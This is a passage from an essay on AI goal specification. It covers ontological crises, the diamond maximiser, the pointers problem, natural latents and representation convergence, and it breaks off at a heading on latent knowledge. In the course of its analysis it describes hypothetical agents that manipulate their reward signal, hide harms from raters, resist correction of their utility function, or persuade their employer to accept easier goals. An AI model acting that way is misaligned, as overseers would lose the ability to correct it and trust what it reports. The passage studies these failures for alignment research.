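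De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this situation an ontological crisis. The agent's goal refers to states or objects in its old model, so it may have no definite meaning in the new one. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its utility does too. The agent then adopts a quantum model, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined and may not be included at all. It has to reinterpret its goal before it can plan, but the goal doesn't specify how.

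If an agent foresaw that a new world model would no longer contain what its goal refers to, it might resist adopting the model, as agents with belief-based rewards sometimes would. But a designer who wants a capable agent needs it to learn, and so needs a rule for translating the goal into the new model.

### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc's rule gives each state in the new model the score of the old state, or mixture of old states, that it most resembles. He applies it to models with a short list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves between states, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the resulting state. The matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and the matrix $A$ holds the probabilities of the readings in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

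The map $\phi$ turns each new state $s$ into a probability distribution over old states $r$. The translated utility function is then an average of old scores:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_r \phi(r\mid s)\,U_0(r)$$

A learned model's states don't have meaningful names, so $\phi$ should depend only on how the states behave. If the new model is the old one with its states relabelled, $\phi$ should undo the relabelling. It should come close to doing so if the two models are nearly the same.

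To find such a map, de Blanc also looks for a return map from old states to new ones. He writes it $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse. He then asks how well each model can stand in for the other. One can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the present state into the old model, predicting there, and translating the answer back. The best pair of maps makes these detours as accurate as possible in both directions, for movements and for sensor readings. It minimises

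$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly one distribution approximates another and is zero when they match. (The two sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words, because his printed formula has an extra map in each that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices.)

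### The corridor

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it pushes against an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

His program started from random maps and kept making small improvements until none helped. The table gives the best map from ten runs.

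| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| First (left end) | First |
| Second | Second |
| Third | Second with probability 0.503, third with probability 0.496 |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth |

Only the middle cell has no counterpart, so the map splits it about evenly between two old cells.

The old scores for the right-end goal were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The right end is still the only position that scores 1, so the goal carries over to the new model intact.

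The right end is an easy case because the agent gets a sensor reading there that occurs nowhere else. An interior goal is harder, but de Blanc's published map also determines what would happen to it. Suppose the original goal was to stand in the third of the four cells.

| Goal in the four-cell model | Old scores | Scores for the five new cells |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
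| Stand in the third cell | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 |
| Stand as far right as possible | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 2.49, 3, 4 |

The agent with the third-cell goal now prefers the fourth of five cells and counts the third as about half a success. That is reasonable if the designer meant "one step from the right-hand wall". If the designer chose the third cell because a charging point stands two steps from the left-hand wall, the agent now prefers the wrong cell. The four-cell model did not distinguish the two meanings because both referred to its third cell.

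The change also affects what the agent does. It cannot stand still, so in the old model the best it could do was visit the third cell every other step, and it had no preference between the second and fourth cells for the steps in between. Under the new scores, pacing between the third and fourth cells averages 0.748 per step and pacing between the fourth and fifth averages only 0.5, so the agent now has a firm preference where it had none before.

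De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends, but the middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise nearly always as one of its neighbours. Translation also distorts predictions. An agent that moves right from the middle cell is certain to arrive in the fourth, but predicting the move through the old model gives the fourth cell a probability of about 0.36 and the right end about 0.50. Some loss is unavoidable when four states have to represent five, and it is concentrated in the part of the world that the old model left out.

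De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and offers it to start the discussion. The search can stop at a map that is only locally best, and an agent that settled on a different map might transfer its goal to a different cell. The calculation is impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and de Blanc leaves time steps of different lengths and continuous models to others. Because the method averages the scores of old states, no new state can score above the best old state or below the worst. If the paperclip agent's old model had no state with more than a million clips, discovering that a billion were possible would not make any state worth more than the old maximum.

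### Evaluating with the old model

One way to avoid translation is to define utility on sense data, since an agent's possible observations stay the same when its theories change. AIXI does this with its reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the agent may learn to manipulate the signal, as it would with a delusion box.

Another approach is to keep the agent's old model and forbid any other. Eliezer Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser shows what can go wrong. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a page on the reference site Arbital, asks for the design of a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it had vast computing power. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems easy to define. The page defines it as carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The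 program's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. Nobody has solved even a simplified version, in which the program runs on a computer that the rest of the universe can't damage and meets no other agents like itself.

Another of his Arbital articles, *Ontology identification problem*, separates two difficulties. The designer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since something unknown may underlie protons and quarks. Or the designer may know exactly what diamonds are but be unable to find them in the agent's model. This second difficulty is a problem of connecting the goal's terms to the world, and it arises even if physics is complete.

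The copy of *Ontology identification* on the forum LessWrong describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build a variant of AIXI called AIXI-atomic, whose only hypotheses are simulations of universes made of classical atoms. Each simulated atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. Every hypothesis uses this format, so the function can always return a number.

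AIXI-atomic's hypotheses don't include the real universe. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent can predict the experiments, but it now tries to increase the number of diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer, because its utility function counts only diamonds made of fundamental carbon atoms. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what the agent would do. There is no reason to expect it to fill our universe with diamonds.

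He adds that an agent which did believe in quarks, but whose utility function gave the same constant to every universe made of them, would behave identically. A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the small probability that carbon atoms are fundamental after all, $c$ the constant, and $N(a)$ the number of diamonds expected in that unlikely case if the agent takes action $a$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]=(1-p)\,c+p\,N(a)$$

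The first term is the same for every action, so only $N(a)$ affects the choice. The ranking of actions is the same whether $p$ is one in ten or one in a trillion. The agent therefore bases its choice entirely on a possibility that it considers almost certainly false, and this choice is correct by its own utility function.

A milder version would try to keep the goal fixed by letting the agent predict with the new model and use the old one only for evaluation. The agent would still need the map $\phi$ from each predicted new state to an old state before it could look up the score, and the proposal doesn't specify $\phi$.

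### Goals whose object turns out not to exist

Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, considers a goal that no mapping from the old world model to the new one would obviously preserve. He sees a tension between an advanced AI's reasons to improve its world model and its reasons to keep its goals. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it promotes compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and finds that there are no souls. Tegmark asks "Now what?" and suggests that other goals, such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life, might turn out to be undefined in the same way.

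The answer depends on how the function handles a missing object. If the new model can still represent souls, the function returns 0 for every plan in every world without them, and the same calculation applies as for AIXI-atomic. As long as the agent gives souls any probability at all, it keeps promoting church attendance, because its plans affect the score only in worlds with souls. If the probability is exactly zero, all plans tie. The goal becomes undefined only if the new model cannot represent souls. If the written function had a second part, such as reducing disease, that part would come to dominate the agent's choices as its belief in souls faded. The utility function would be unchanged, though an observer would probably say that the agent had lost its faith and changed its goals.

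Tegmark concludes that the only programmable goals sure to stay well defined are those expressed purely in physical quantities, such as arrangements of particles, energy or entropy, but he doesn't recommend them. A closed system tends to maximise its entropy anyway and ends up uniform and lifeless, and he knows of no physical quantity that is largest in a world where humans survive. A complete goal of this kind would also have to rank more than a googolplex of possible arrangements, most of them with no stars, planets or people, and it is unclear who could judge how good those arrangements are.

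His guarantee seems too strong even for the goals he accepts. De Blanc's temperature goal concerns a physical quantity, but it runs into trouble because the programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. A goal about arrangements of particles would face the same problem if physicists found that particles are not fundamental. A goal's stability depends less on whether its terms come from physics than on whether later theories still contain something that plays the same role.

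Tegmark also argues that an AI that understood itself might subvert its programmed goal, as people subvert their genes' "goal" by using contraception. Like other comparisons with evolution, this one fits trained networks better than it fits a machine that plans using a goal written into it.

### The closest concept that survives

After physicists discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles, almost everyone still wanted a warm house. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* generalizes from this case: if an agent learns that something it values consists of something else, it should by default value what that thing consists of in the same way. Someone who prized warmth for its own sake could conclude from the discovery that the universe contains no real heat and nothing worth having. Under the rule, they would instead conclude that heat has always been the motion of particles,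 and go on valuing it.

An agent can have coherent preferences whether it erases its interest in heat or transfers that interest to particle motion, so consistency doesn't favor either reaction. Arbital accordingly presents the rule as advice about what one should do and appeals to the intuitions of people who haven't made up their minds. A planner with a written function has no such intuitions. It will react however its designer programmed it to, and afterwards it will defend the result as its goal.

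How hard it is to transfer a goal depends on how the old and new models are related. Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, sorts the cases by difficulty. The easiest cases have bridge laws, which link a term in one theory to a term in another, such as heat to molecular motion. Cases are harder when one old category corresponds to many different things in the new model. Pain, for instance, may be one brain state in a human and another in a chimpanzee, so a single law can't cover both. The hardest cases are those where the old words take on new meanings, as "mass" did between Newton's theory and Einstein's. Pärnpuu thinks an agent would need to understand both theories to make that transfer, and that observations alone wouldn't be enough.

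Even an easy transfer can raise a case that the old goal doesn't cover. A diamond maximiser that discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital's definition of diamond allows any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have written that clause. Yudkowsky compares the case to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People accustomed to whole human minds discover that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them. Redefining "person" in terms of those parts requires deciding what to value, and learning more about chimpanzee brains won't settle that.

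In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about which concepts are sure to survive a change of world model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers and never directly observes. Bob could be a later version of Alice with a better theory. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that the value of his determines the value of hers.

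A latent variable mediates between the two parts if they are independent of each other once its value is known. It is redundant if either part alone is enough to determine it. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Two well-separated chunks of gas have the same temperature, so it can be determined from either one, and once it is known, the details of one chunk carry no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable mediates, she has her guarantee exactly when it is also redundant. The guarantee covers every variable Bob might use, provided that his also mediates, because a mediating variable must contain all the information the two parts share, including any redundant quantity.

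The result tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches give the same answer, so the answer is almost redundant. The theorem implies that a person who knows only the coin's bias is uncertain about the answer by at most about 0.12 bits on average, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

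This offers some hope for de Blanc's agent. A quantum model that explains the same observations will still determine the quantity that separate chunks of gas share, so the goal can still refer to something if the designer ties it to that quantity rather than to moving atoms. The same reasoning applies to the paperclip agent. If photographs of an undisturbed shelf on Monday and on Tuesday are each enough to count the clips, the count is redundant, and any later model that accounts for everything the two photographs have in common will also determine the count. This doesn't work for souls, because no two observations each reveal how many there are.

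The theorem applies only where the old and new models agree in their predictions, but an agent usually changes its model because the old one predicted something wrongly. Many quantities are not redundant, and for some pairs of observations no variable meets both conditions. The guarantee also doesn't distinguish a real shelf of clips from a convincing picture of one, if the picture stays up from Monday to Tuesday.

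### When several translations fit

Stuart Armstrong treats ontological crises as one case of a broader problem that he calls model splintering. A rule can be clear in a rough model and become ambiguous in a finer one, even if nothing it refers to has disappeared. Suppose the paperclip agent's first model divides objects into clips and non-clips, and every clip it has encountered is made of steel, has the familiar looped shape and holds paper. A finer model records material, shape and function separately. The old goal could now mean counting steel clips, looped objects or things that hold paper. As long as these features go together, the three readings give the same total. Once someone can make plastic clips, or looped steel ornaments that hold nothing, the choice of which factory to build depends on the reading.

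Armstrong's follow-up, *Reward splintering for AI design*, suggests extending the goal with meta-preferences, which are preferences about how to extend one's preferences, such as a liking for simplicity, consistency or analogy with other values. If several extensions remain, the agent should adopt a conservative mix of them. One such mix scores each plan by its least favourable reading. Suppose a factory for ornaments would produce 1,000 units by the first two readings and none by the third, while a factory for ordinary clips would produce 600 by all three. The ornament factory has the higher average, 667 to 600, but the conservative rule chooses the clip factory because its lowest score is 600 rather than 0. An agent with this rule gives up some average output to favour plans that clearly serve its goal.

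The agent could also ask its programmers which reading of the goal they meant. Yudkowsky recommends this for ambiguous cases, but points out that the instruction to ask must itself refer to the programmers, and the agent may lose track of them in the same way. If it defines programmers as made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it doesn't know whom to ask.

De Blanc suggests dealing with the problem before the agent starts. The programmer writes a utility function for one model that people can understand, and a program translates it to every other model in a large family. The agent begins with a probability for each model. Learning that the corridor has five cells is then an ordinary change of belief, like learning that a machine jams more often than expected, because every state of every model already has a score. Translating early doesn't make the translation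 more accurate, and the third-cell goal would still end up in the fourth cell. But the designers could inspect the result and correct it while the agent was switched off. The method fails if the family doesn't include the true model. The agent would then adopt whichever model fits best, as AIXI-atomic adopts its giant computer.

Designers would probably run into these problems long before a machine discovers new physics. Yudkowsky notes that a realistic agent would model the world at several levels of detail rather than entirely in atoms, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would switch to a more efficient representation of diamonds well before it learned anything new about what they are made of. He knew of no theory of how to reason with such a model, even with unlimited computing power.

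According to a 2011 classification by Armstrong, which Pärnpuu reports, an AI that no longer understands the world at all poses no danger, and one whose utility is so scrambled that the AI can't affect it poses little. Armstrong rated the danger highest when a crisis adds a lot of noise to the utility function, because people would struggle to detect the change.

### Whether science requires fluid values

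In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (Human Iterations, 2016), the writer William Gillis argues that ontological crises rule out the standard paperclip maximiser. People usually survive a change of worldview, he thinks, because human minds are untidy. Instead of a single utility function, a person has many partly independent processes, which are active at different times and carry different weights. Each processes the new idea in its own way, and when they later merge, the person's values have shifted a little. If this is the only way through an ontological crisis, Gillis argues, any mind capable of science must have values that can drift. An AI would need to do pioneering science to become dangerously powerful, for example by solving protein folding or modelling human minds. He concludes that an AI capable of taking over would already have drifted from paperclips to some other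 goal, possibly a stranger one. One too rigid to drift would be too limited to take over, and people could see it coming and destroy it.

The argument depends on the "if", and Gillis doesn't show that an agent has no other way to handle a change of world model. De Blanc's corridor agent is a small counterexample. It replaces its model, keeps its right-end goal exactly and has no competing inner processes. AIXI-atomic is a more extreme one, since it learns to predict quantum experiments while its utility function never changes. AIXI-atomic also gives Gillis some support, because a machine built like that would not cover our universe in diamonds or paperclips. But that would be because its fixed goal had come to refer to some other universe, not because its values had drifted or it was bad at science.

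His examples of science also don't seem to threaten the paperclip goal. Working out how a protein folds doesn't require a new idea of what a paperclip is. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures in a 2020 protein-folding contest with high accuracy. It is a trained network with no goals about the world, so it can't show whether an agent's values would change, but it does show that a system can do this science without being open to a change of values. An accurate model of human minds would add beliefs about what people want, and a planner that counts clips would use those beliefs to make clips.

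Some current agents revise their goals and their picture of the world together. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and aims the player has to discover. The agent keeps three descriptions in ordinary language, covering the objects and their types, how the objects behave, and candidate goals and unresolved hypotheses. It also keeps executable programs for prediction and reward. The agent can revise all of these as it explores. The candidate goals are guesses about what the game rewards, so the agent is still trying to win when it changes them, even though this looks like the mobility that Gillis has in mind.

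Gillis's argument applies less well to the paperclip agent than to minds like the ones he describes, in which the same network stores both values and beliefs. When such a mind learns a new theory, it adjusts connections that its values also use, so changing either can unintentionally change the other. The paperclip agent's utility function is in a separate file that learning doesn't change, and a paperclip is a large, ordinary object that the agent could still count under most new theories of matter.

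## Connecting a goal's terms to things in the world

An agent can carry a paperclip goal over to a new theory of matter only if it was counting paperclips under the old one. A designer who writes "count paperclips" has certain objects in mind, but the code can refer only to something in the agent's model. Even when the agent first runs, that may not be what the designer meant.

### Caring about what one cannot observe

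Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, studies the difficulty in an idealised person who has a probabilistic model of the world and acts to maximise expected utility. Very little of what this person cares about is sense data. Light reaches the eye, and from it the person infers trees, cars and other people's moods. These are latent variables in the person's model, and utility depends on them. If $X$ stands for all the variables in the model $M$, the person chooses the action $a$ that maximises

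$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(X)\mid a,\,M\big]$$

The expectation is the person's own estimate, but the person wants $u(X)$ itself to be high. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system wants the name to be there, even though they will never find out whether it is.

The trouble is that $X$ has meaning only inside $M$. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what it would mean for a helper to satisfy this wish.

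A person can also value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about. To choose an action, the person needs to know only what difference it makes, so they never have to work out how happy the strangers are. Their choices therefore provide no evidence about such values. Suppose a woman cares equally about her neighbours and about a village abroad that she cannot affect. She makes the same choices as she would if she cared only about her neighbours, so an AI that infers her values from her choices can't tell which is true. But the answer may matter for what the AI does. If it runs a factory that would benefit the neighbours by 2 units and harm the village by 5, the factory scores −3 by her real values and +2 by the narrower ones.

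In another of Wentworth's cases, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a distant country. People would much prefer a world without it, but they rank a world lower only if they happen to see a mass grave, most likely in a picture of a news broadcast. The AI concludes that people dislike mass graves in the news, so it favours worlds in which the killing goes unreported. It has learned to raise people's estimate of their utility rather than the utility itself.

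Having the AI describe its possible actions for people to rank might work if people had accurate models of the world and unlimited time to think. In practice, they can't trace the consequences of most actions, and they would get others wrong. Their models may not include some actions at all, just as a premodern person's model would not have included genetic engineering.

Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. The problem is to determine which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means. Ghosts and perpetual motion machines probably have no corresponding variables. Trees are more likely to have them, because examining one tree provides information about others, so even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern.

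### Two models at the same time

In an ontological crisis, a single agent replaces its old model with a new one. In the pointers problem, the designer's model and the agent's model exist side by side. Translation is harder in this case because de Blanc's map between models requires complete descriptions of both, and nobody can write out everything a programmer means by "paperclip". An AI can observe the programmer's behavior and perhaps scan their brain, and the programmer can introspect, but not completely or reliably.

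According to Wentworth, a helpful AI therefore has a problem whichever model it uses. It will predict badly wherever the person is wrong if it uses the person's model, but the terms that express the person's values may be undefined in its own, better model.

A review posted beneath *The Pointers Problem* suggests a way out, starting from the fact that people learn. The reviewer treats the person's picture of the world as a loose framework that many detailed theories could fill in. The framework has its own set of states, and a reward function $r$ gives each of them a score. Every detailed hypothesis must then include an interpretation map $\iota$ from its own states to those of the framework, and the agent scores a detailed state $s$ as

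$$r(\iota(s))$$

A hypothesis that describes the world as atoms and one that describes it as quantum fields would each include a map to "clip" or "no clip", so the agent could switch between them without losing its goal. This resembles de Blanc's suggestion to translate the goal into every model before the agent starts.

The reviewer also says that the AI should start from the person's beliefs as well as their values, so that the person has reason to trust it. But if the person already acts almost perfectly on those beliefs, the AI seems to have no way of doing better. The reviewer answers that the AI can have different sensors and different means of acting, including access to a powerful computer. This proposal clarifies what a solution would look like, but somebody still has to write the framework and make sure that the term "clip" in it means what they intend.

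### A permanent goal that is wrong from the start

A goal written by hand can still refer to the wrong thing. Suppose variable 4,817 in a learned world model tracks the weight of steel in a warehouse. An engineer searching the model for something that tracks paperclips tests this variable when the warehouse holds no other steel, and finds that it rises and falls with the number of clips in every test. The engineer makes its value the agent's utility function. Scrap steel is cheaper than paperclips, so the agent buys scrap.

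Nobody has edited the function, fooled a sensor or changed the world model. The planner uses the function for every decision, and the function's only term keeps referring to the same thing. The goal is stable in every sense, but it was never about paperclips. Like the agent that preferred rocks to diamonds, this agent has a reason to prevent anyone from correcting its function.

Readers of Wentworth's essay also debated whether there is any fact about what a physical system wants. One objected that a human body seems to want different things when described at different levels of detail, so "human values" may not refer to anything in particular. The reply compared the human to a robot whose designer wrote in a utility function and a world model. An engineer who describes the robot as a circuit might attribute one goal to it, someone who reads its machine code might attribute another, and some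 of its parts may have small control loops. But it is clear what the designer means by "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot", because the phrase expresses a concept in the designer's own model, and that model determines the relevant level of description. Specifying exactly which physical thing the phrase refers to is another instance of the pointers problem.

The reply seems right, and it also applies to claims that a goal has stayed the same. A compiler might change every byte of the counting function without changing any number it returns, and most designers would say the goal was the same. If an update renumbered the variables so that variable 4,817 held the temperature, every byte of the function would be unchanged, but the same designers would say the goal had changed. They judge by what they think the code is for, which is not written in the code.

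### Demski's variations

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the pointers problem its name, thinks several difficulties here are easy to confuse with one another. In all of them, he assumes that an approximation of someone's values is rarely good enough once a powerful agent optimises it.

One difficulty is that people can't fully evaluate their own values. Even a perfect simulation of a person's judgement could examine only part of each possible world, so a search for the worlds the person rates highest would favour those whose faults are in the unexamined parts. Demski asks what it would mean to evaluate a person's values better than the person can. Proposals include letting the person think for longer or hear objections from opposing AIs.

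Even unlimited data about a person's behaviour doesn't identify their values. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, or may hate tea and choose as badly as possible. Stuart Armstrong has shown that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because the explanation with every value reversed can be about as simple as the correct one. People usually understand one another's wishes, so Demski infers that they start with useful assumptions about each other, which an AI would need too.

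Demski uses depression to illustrate the mismatch between models. People speak of it as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms. Many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single condition behind them. Suppose an AI models all these links between symptoms accurately and has no variable for depression. It should be able to treat people better than they could treat themselves, but their goal, "end depression", refers to something missing from its model. It would fail them if it just persuaded them that their depression was gone, or if it went back to their cruder model.

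Demski doubts that translating between the two models is the right remedy, since there may be no good translation. He suggests that the AI should use whichever models people would trust, by their own standards, to track what they care about. A patient can believe that a good psychiatrist understands depression better than they do, even if the psychiatrist's theory doesn't use the word "depression". This seems a better standard than word-for-word translation, but it requires people to judge which experts deserve trust, and an AI could try to influence that judgement.

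A short instruction such as "do what the designer wants" can refer to values that nobody has described in full. Demski calls such an instruction a compressed pointer. Compressed pointers are vulnerable because the agent may be able to gain by interfering with what they point to. In what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading, the agent interferes with its own score, as it does with a delusion box. In the hard problem, it changes the people whose values it serves so that they become easier to satisfy. For example, an agent told to make "whatever my employer calls a paperclip" might find it easiest to persuade the employer that iron filings are paperclips.

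Whether the agent has a reason to change its employer's wishes depends on which version of the employer the goal refers to. If the agent always serves the employer's wishes as they are at that moment, it gains nothing today by changing tomorrow's wishes, but its goal changes whenever the employer's wishes do. Demski accepts this as no worse than the inconsistency people already show. If the goal refers permanently to the employer's wishes when the agent was first switched on, the goal is stable, but the agent may later resist the employer's corrections or manipulate the employer to serve those earlier wishes. The choice is much like the one between an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function and an agent that foresees them.

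### Why different minds might share concepts

The main hope for solving the pointers problem is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is the idea that any good model of the world will contain roughly the same concepts. If this is true of paperclips, a sufficiently good world model will contain the designer's concept of a paperclip, and the designer only has to find it.

The theorem by Wentworth and Lorell about concepts that survive a change of theory also applies to two minds at the same time. They call a latent variable a natural latent if it meets the theorem's two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

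Wentworth and Lorell give a small example with two pictures. One artist draws random purple and green lines, copies only the green ones, and sends the copy to a second artist, who adds new random purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent over the two finished pictures because anyone can find them in either picture, and once they are known, the purple lines in one picture provide no information about the purple lines in the other. Someone who has seen the first picture needs to remember only the green lines to predict the second.

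Now suppose Alice thinks about the pictures in terms of the green lines, while Bob's model has different hidden variables that also account for everything the pictures share. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's. If Bob's is also a natural latent, each determines the other, so a perfect translation exists in both directions. Bob could use either whole picture as his hidden variable, since each accounts for what the two share, so Alice can be sure of recovering her variable from Bob's only if she could recover it from either picture alone.

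Wentworth and Lorell also give an informal reason to expect different minds to arrive at natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what the two parts share, so a mind that can store or transmit little information has reason to use it. It is also the largest variable that can be read from either part, which makes it useful to a mind that may lose some of its inputs.

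But natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two inspectors each report whether a shelf is full, each says "full" half the time, and they agree on 90% of days. Only a constant can be determined with certainty from either report alone, and a constant doesn't account for their agreement. If Alice uses the first inspector's report as her variable, it accounts for the agreement perfectly, but someone who has only the second report still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a possible 1. The approximate version of the theorem therefore guarantees very little here.

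It is also unclear how many everyday concepts correspond to natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes the writing on natural latents for big gaps, too few worked examples, and a loose connection between the mathematics and the existing examples. Chairs are a difficult case because stools, rocking chairs and airline seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Paperclips come in fewer shapes, but they are partly defined by their use. Even where a natural latent exists, Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The engineer who chose variable 4,817, for example, might have missed a good variable for paperclips elsewhere in the same model.

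### Evidence from trained models

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when they train on different kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming" and extends it to the human brain, but reports no consensus on what the models are converging to.

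Much of the evidence comes from comparing which items two models represent as similar. Researchers give a vision model a set of images and a language model the matching captions. For each image, they find its ten nearest neighbours, the images that the vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption in the language model, then count how many of the ten match. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found a match of 13.5% with 1,024 image-caption pairs, where chance would give about 1%. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs instead, the match fell to 0.8%. Two vision models compared in the same way continued to agree.

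Koepke and colleagues explain the fall in overlap with photographs of cars. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car, so it is the same for both models. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. The overlap remained stable when the researchers scaled the number of neighbours with the collection, at 1% of its size. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

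Other researchers disagree about how far the similarity extends. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can look more alike by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images with captions and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its overall geometric similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the distances between those things.

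*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods to a tree of links connecting the whole dataset, and that it weakens as the test requires distances to match more exactly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, find that about 88% of the links shared between such trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of this evidence is local. They also show that the correction for chance can remove a trend that may be real. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between similarity and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, similarity still rose with size, so they regard overall convergence as an open question.

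Agreement between models on broad categories may not be enough for a hard-coded goal. Two models can both distinguish office supplies from animals but differ on whether a bent staple is a paperclip. An agent that maximises the number of paperclips looks for whatever counts as a paperclip and can be made with the fewest resources, and this may well be something the models classify differently.

Planning systems are closer to the paperclip agent. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models that shared a design but received their images through different vision networks. The planner scores a plan by the squared distance between the predicted final state and an encoded picture of the goal. The formula is the same in each system, but the vision network determines which situations count as close to the goal.

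Li and colleagues then joined the first half of one trained predictor to the second half of another, training only small adapters to connect them. The table shows how often the combined models reached their goals in two simulated environments. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are the vision networks.

| First half | Second half | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
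| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

When used alone, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models succeeded every time in PointMaze and 90% and 86% of the time, respectively, in Wall. So a simple learned translation preserves much of what a planner needs in an easy environment, but sometimes almost none of it in a harder one. Li and colleagues attribute the worst results mainly to the MAE model's weaker planning in Wall.

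A model that used an older vision network, ResNet, never came to resemble the others. It still reached its goal 76% of the time in PointMaze, slightly more often than three of the four DINOv2 models. A competent planner can apparently have a quite different internal organisation, at least in a simple world.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The average similarity between models was 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer became detectable and 0.274 in the later layers. Except in mathematics, the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right. Untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864 with one another, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from how the networks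 process input rather than from anything they have learned about the world.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical difficulty for the Platonic hypothesis that would remain even if networks' representations were perfectly similar. If an internal state occurs in response to both paperclips and photographs of paperclips, it could represent "paperclip" or "paperclip or photograph of one". Two networks could have exactly the same state, and it would still be unclear which concept it represents. Similarity between networks is also only indirect evidence that either of them shares a designer's concept. The evidence suggests that a capable model will probably contain something close to "paperclip", but it gives a designer little assurance about cases at the edge of the concept.

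### Eliciting latent knowledge

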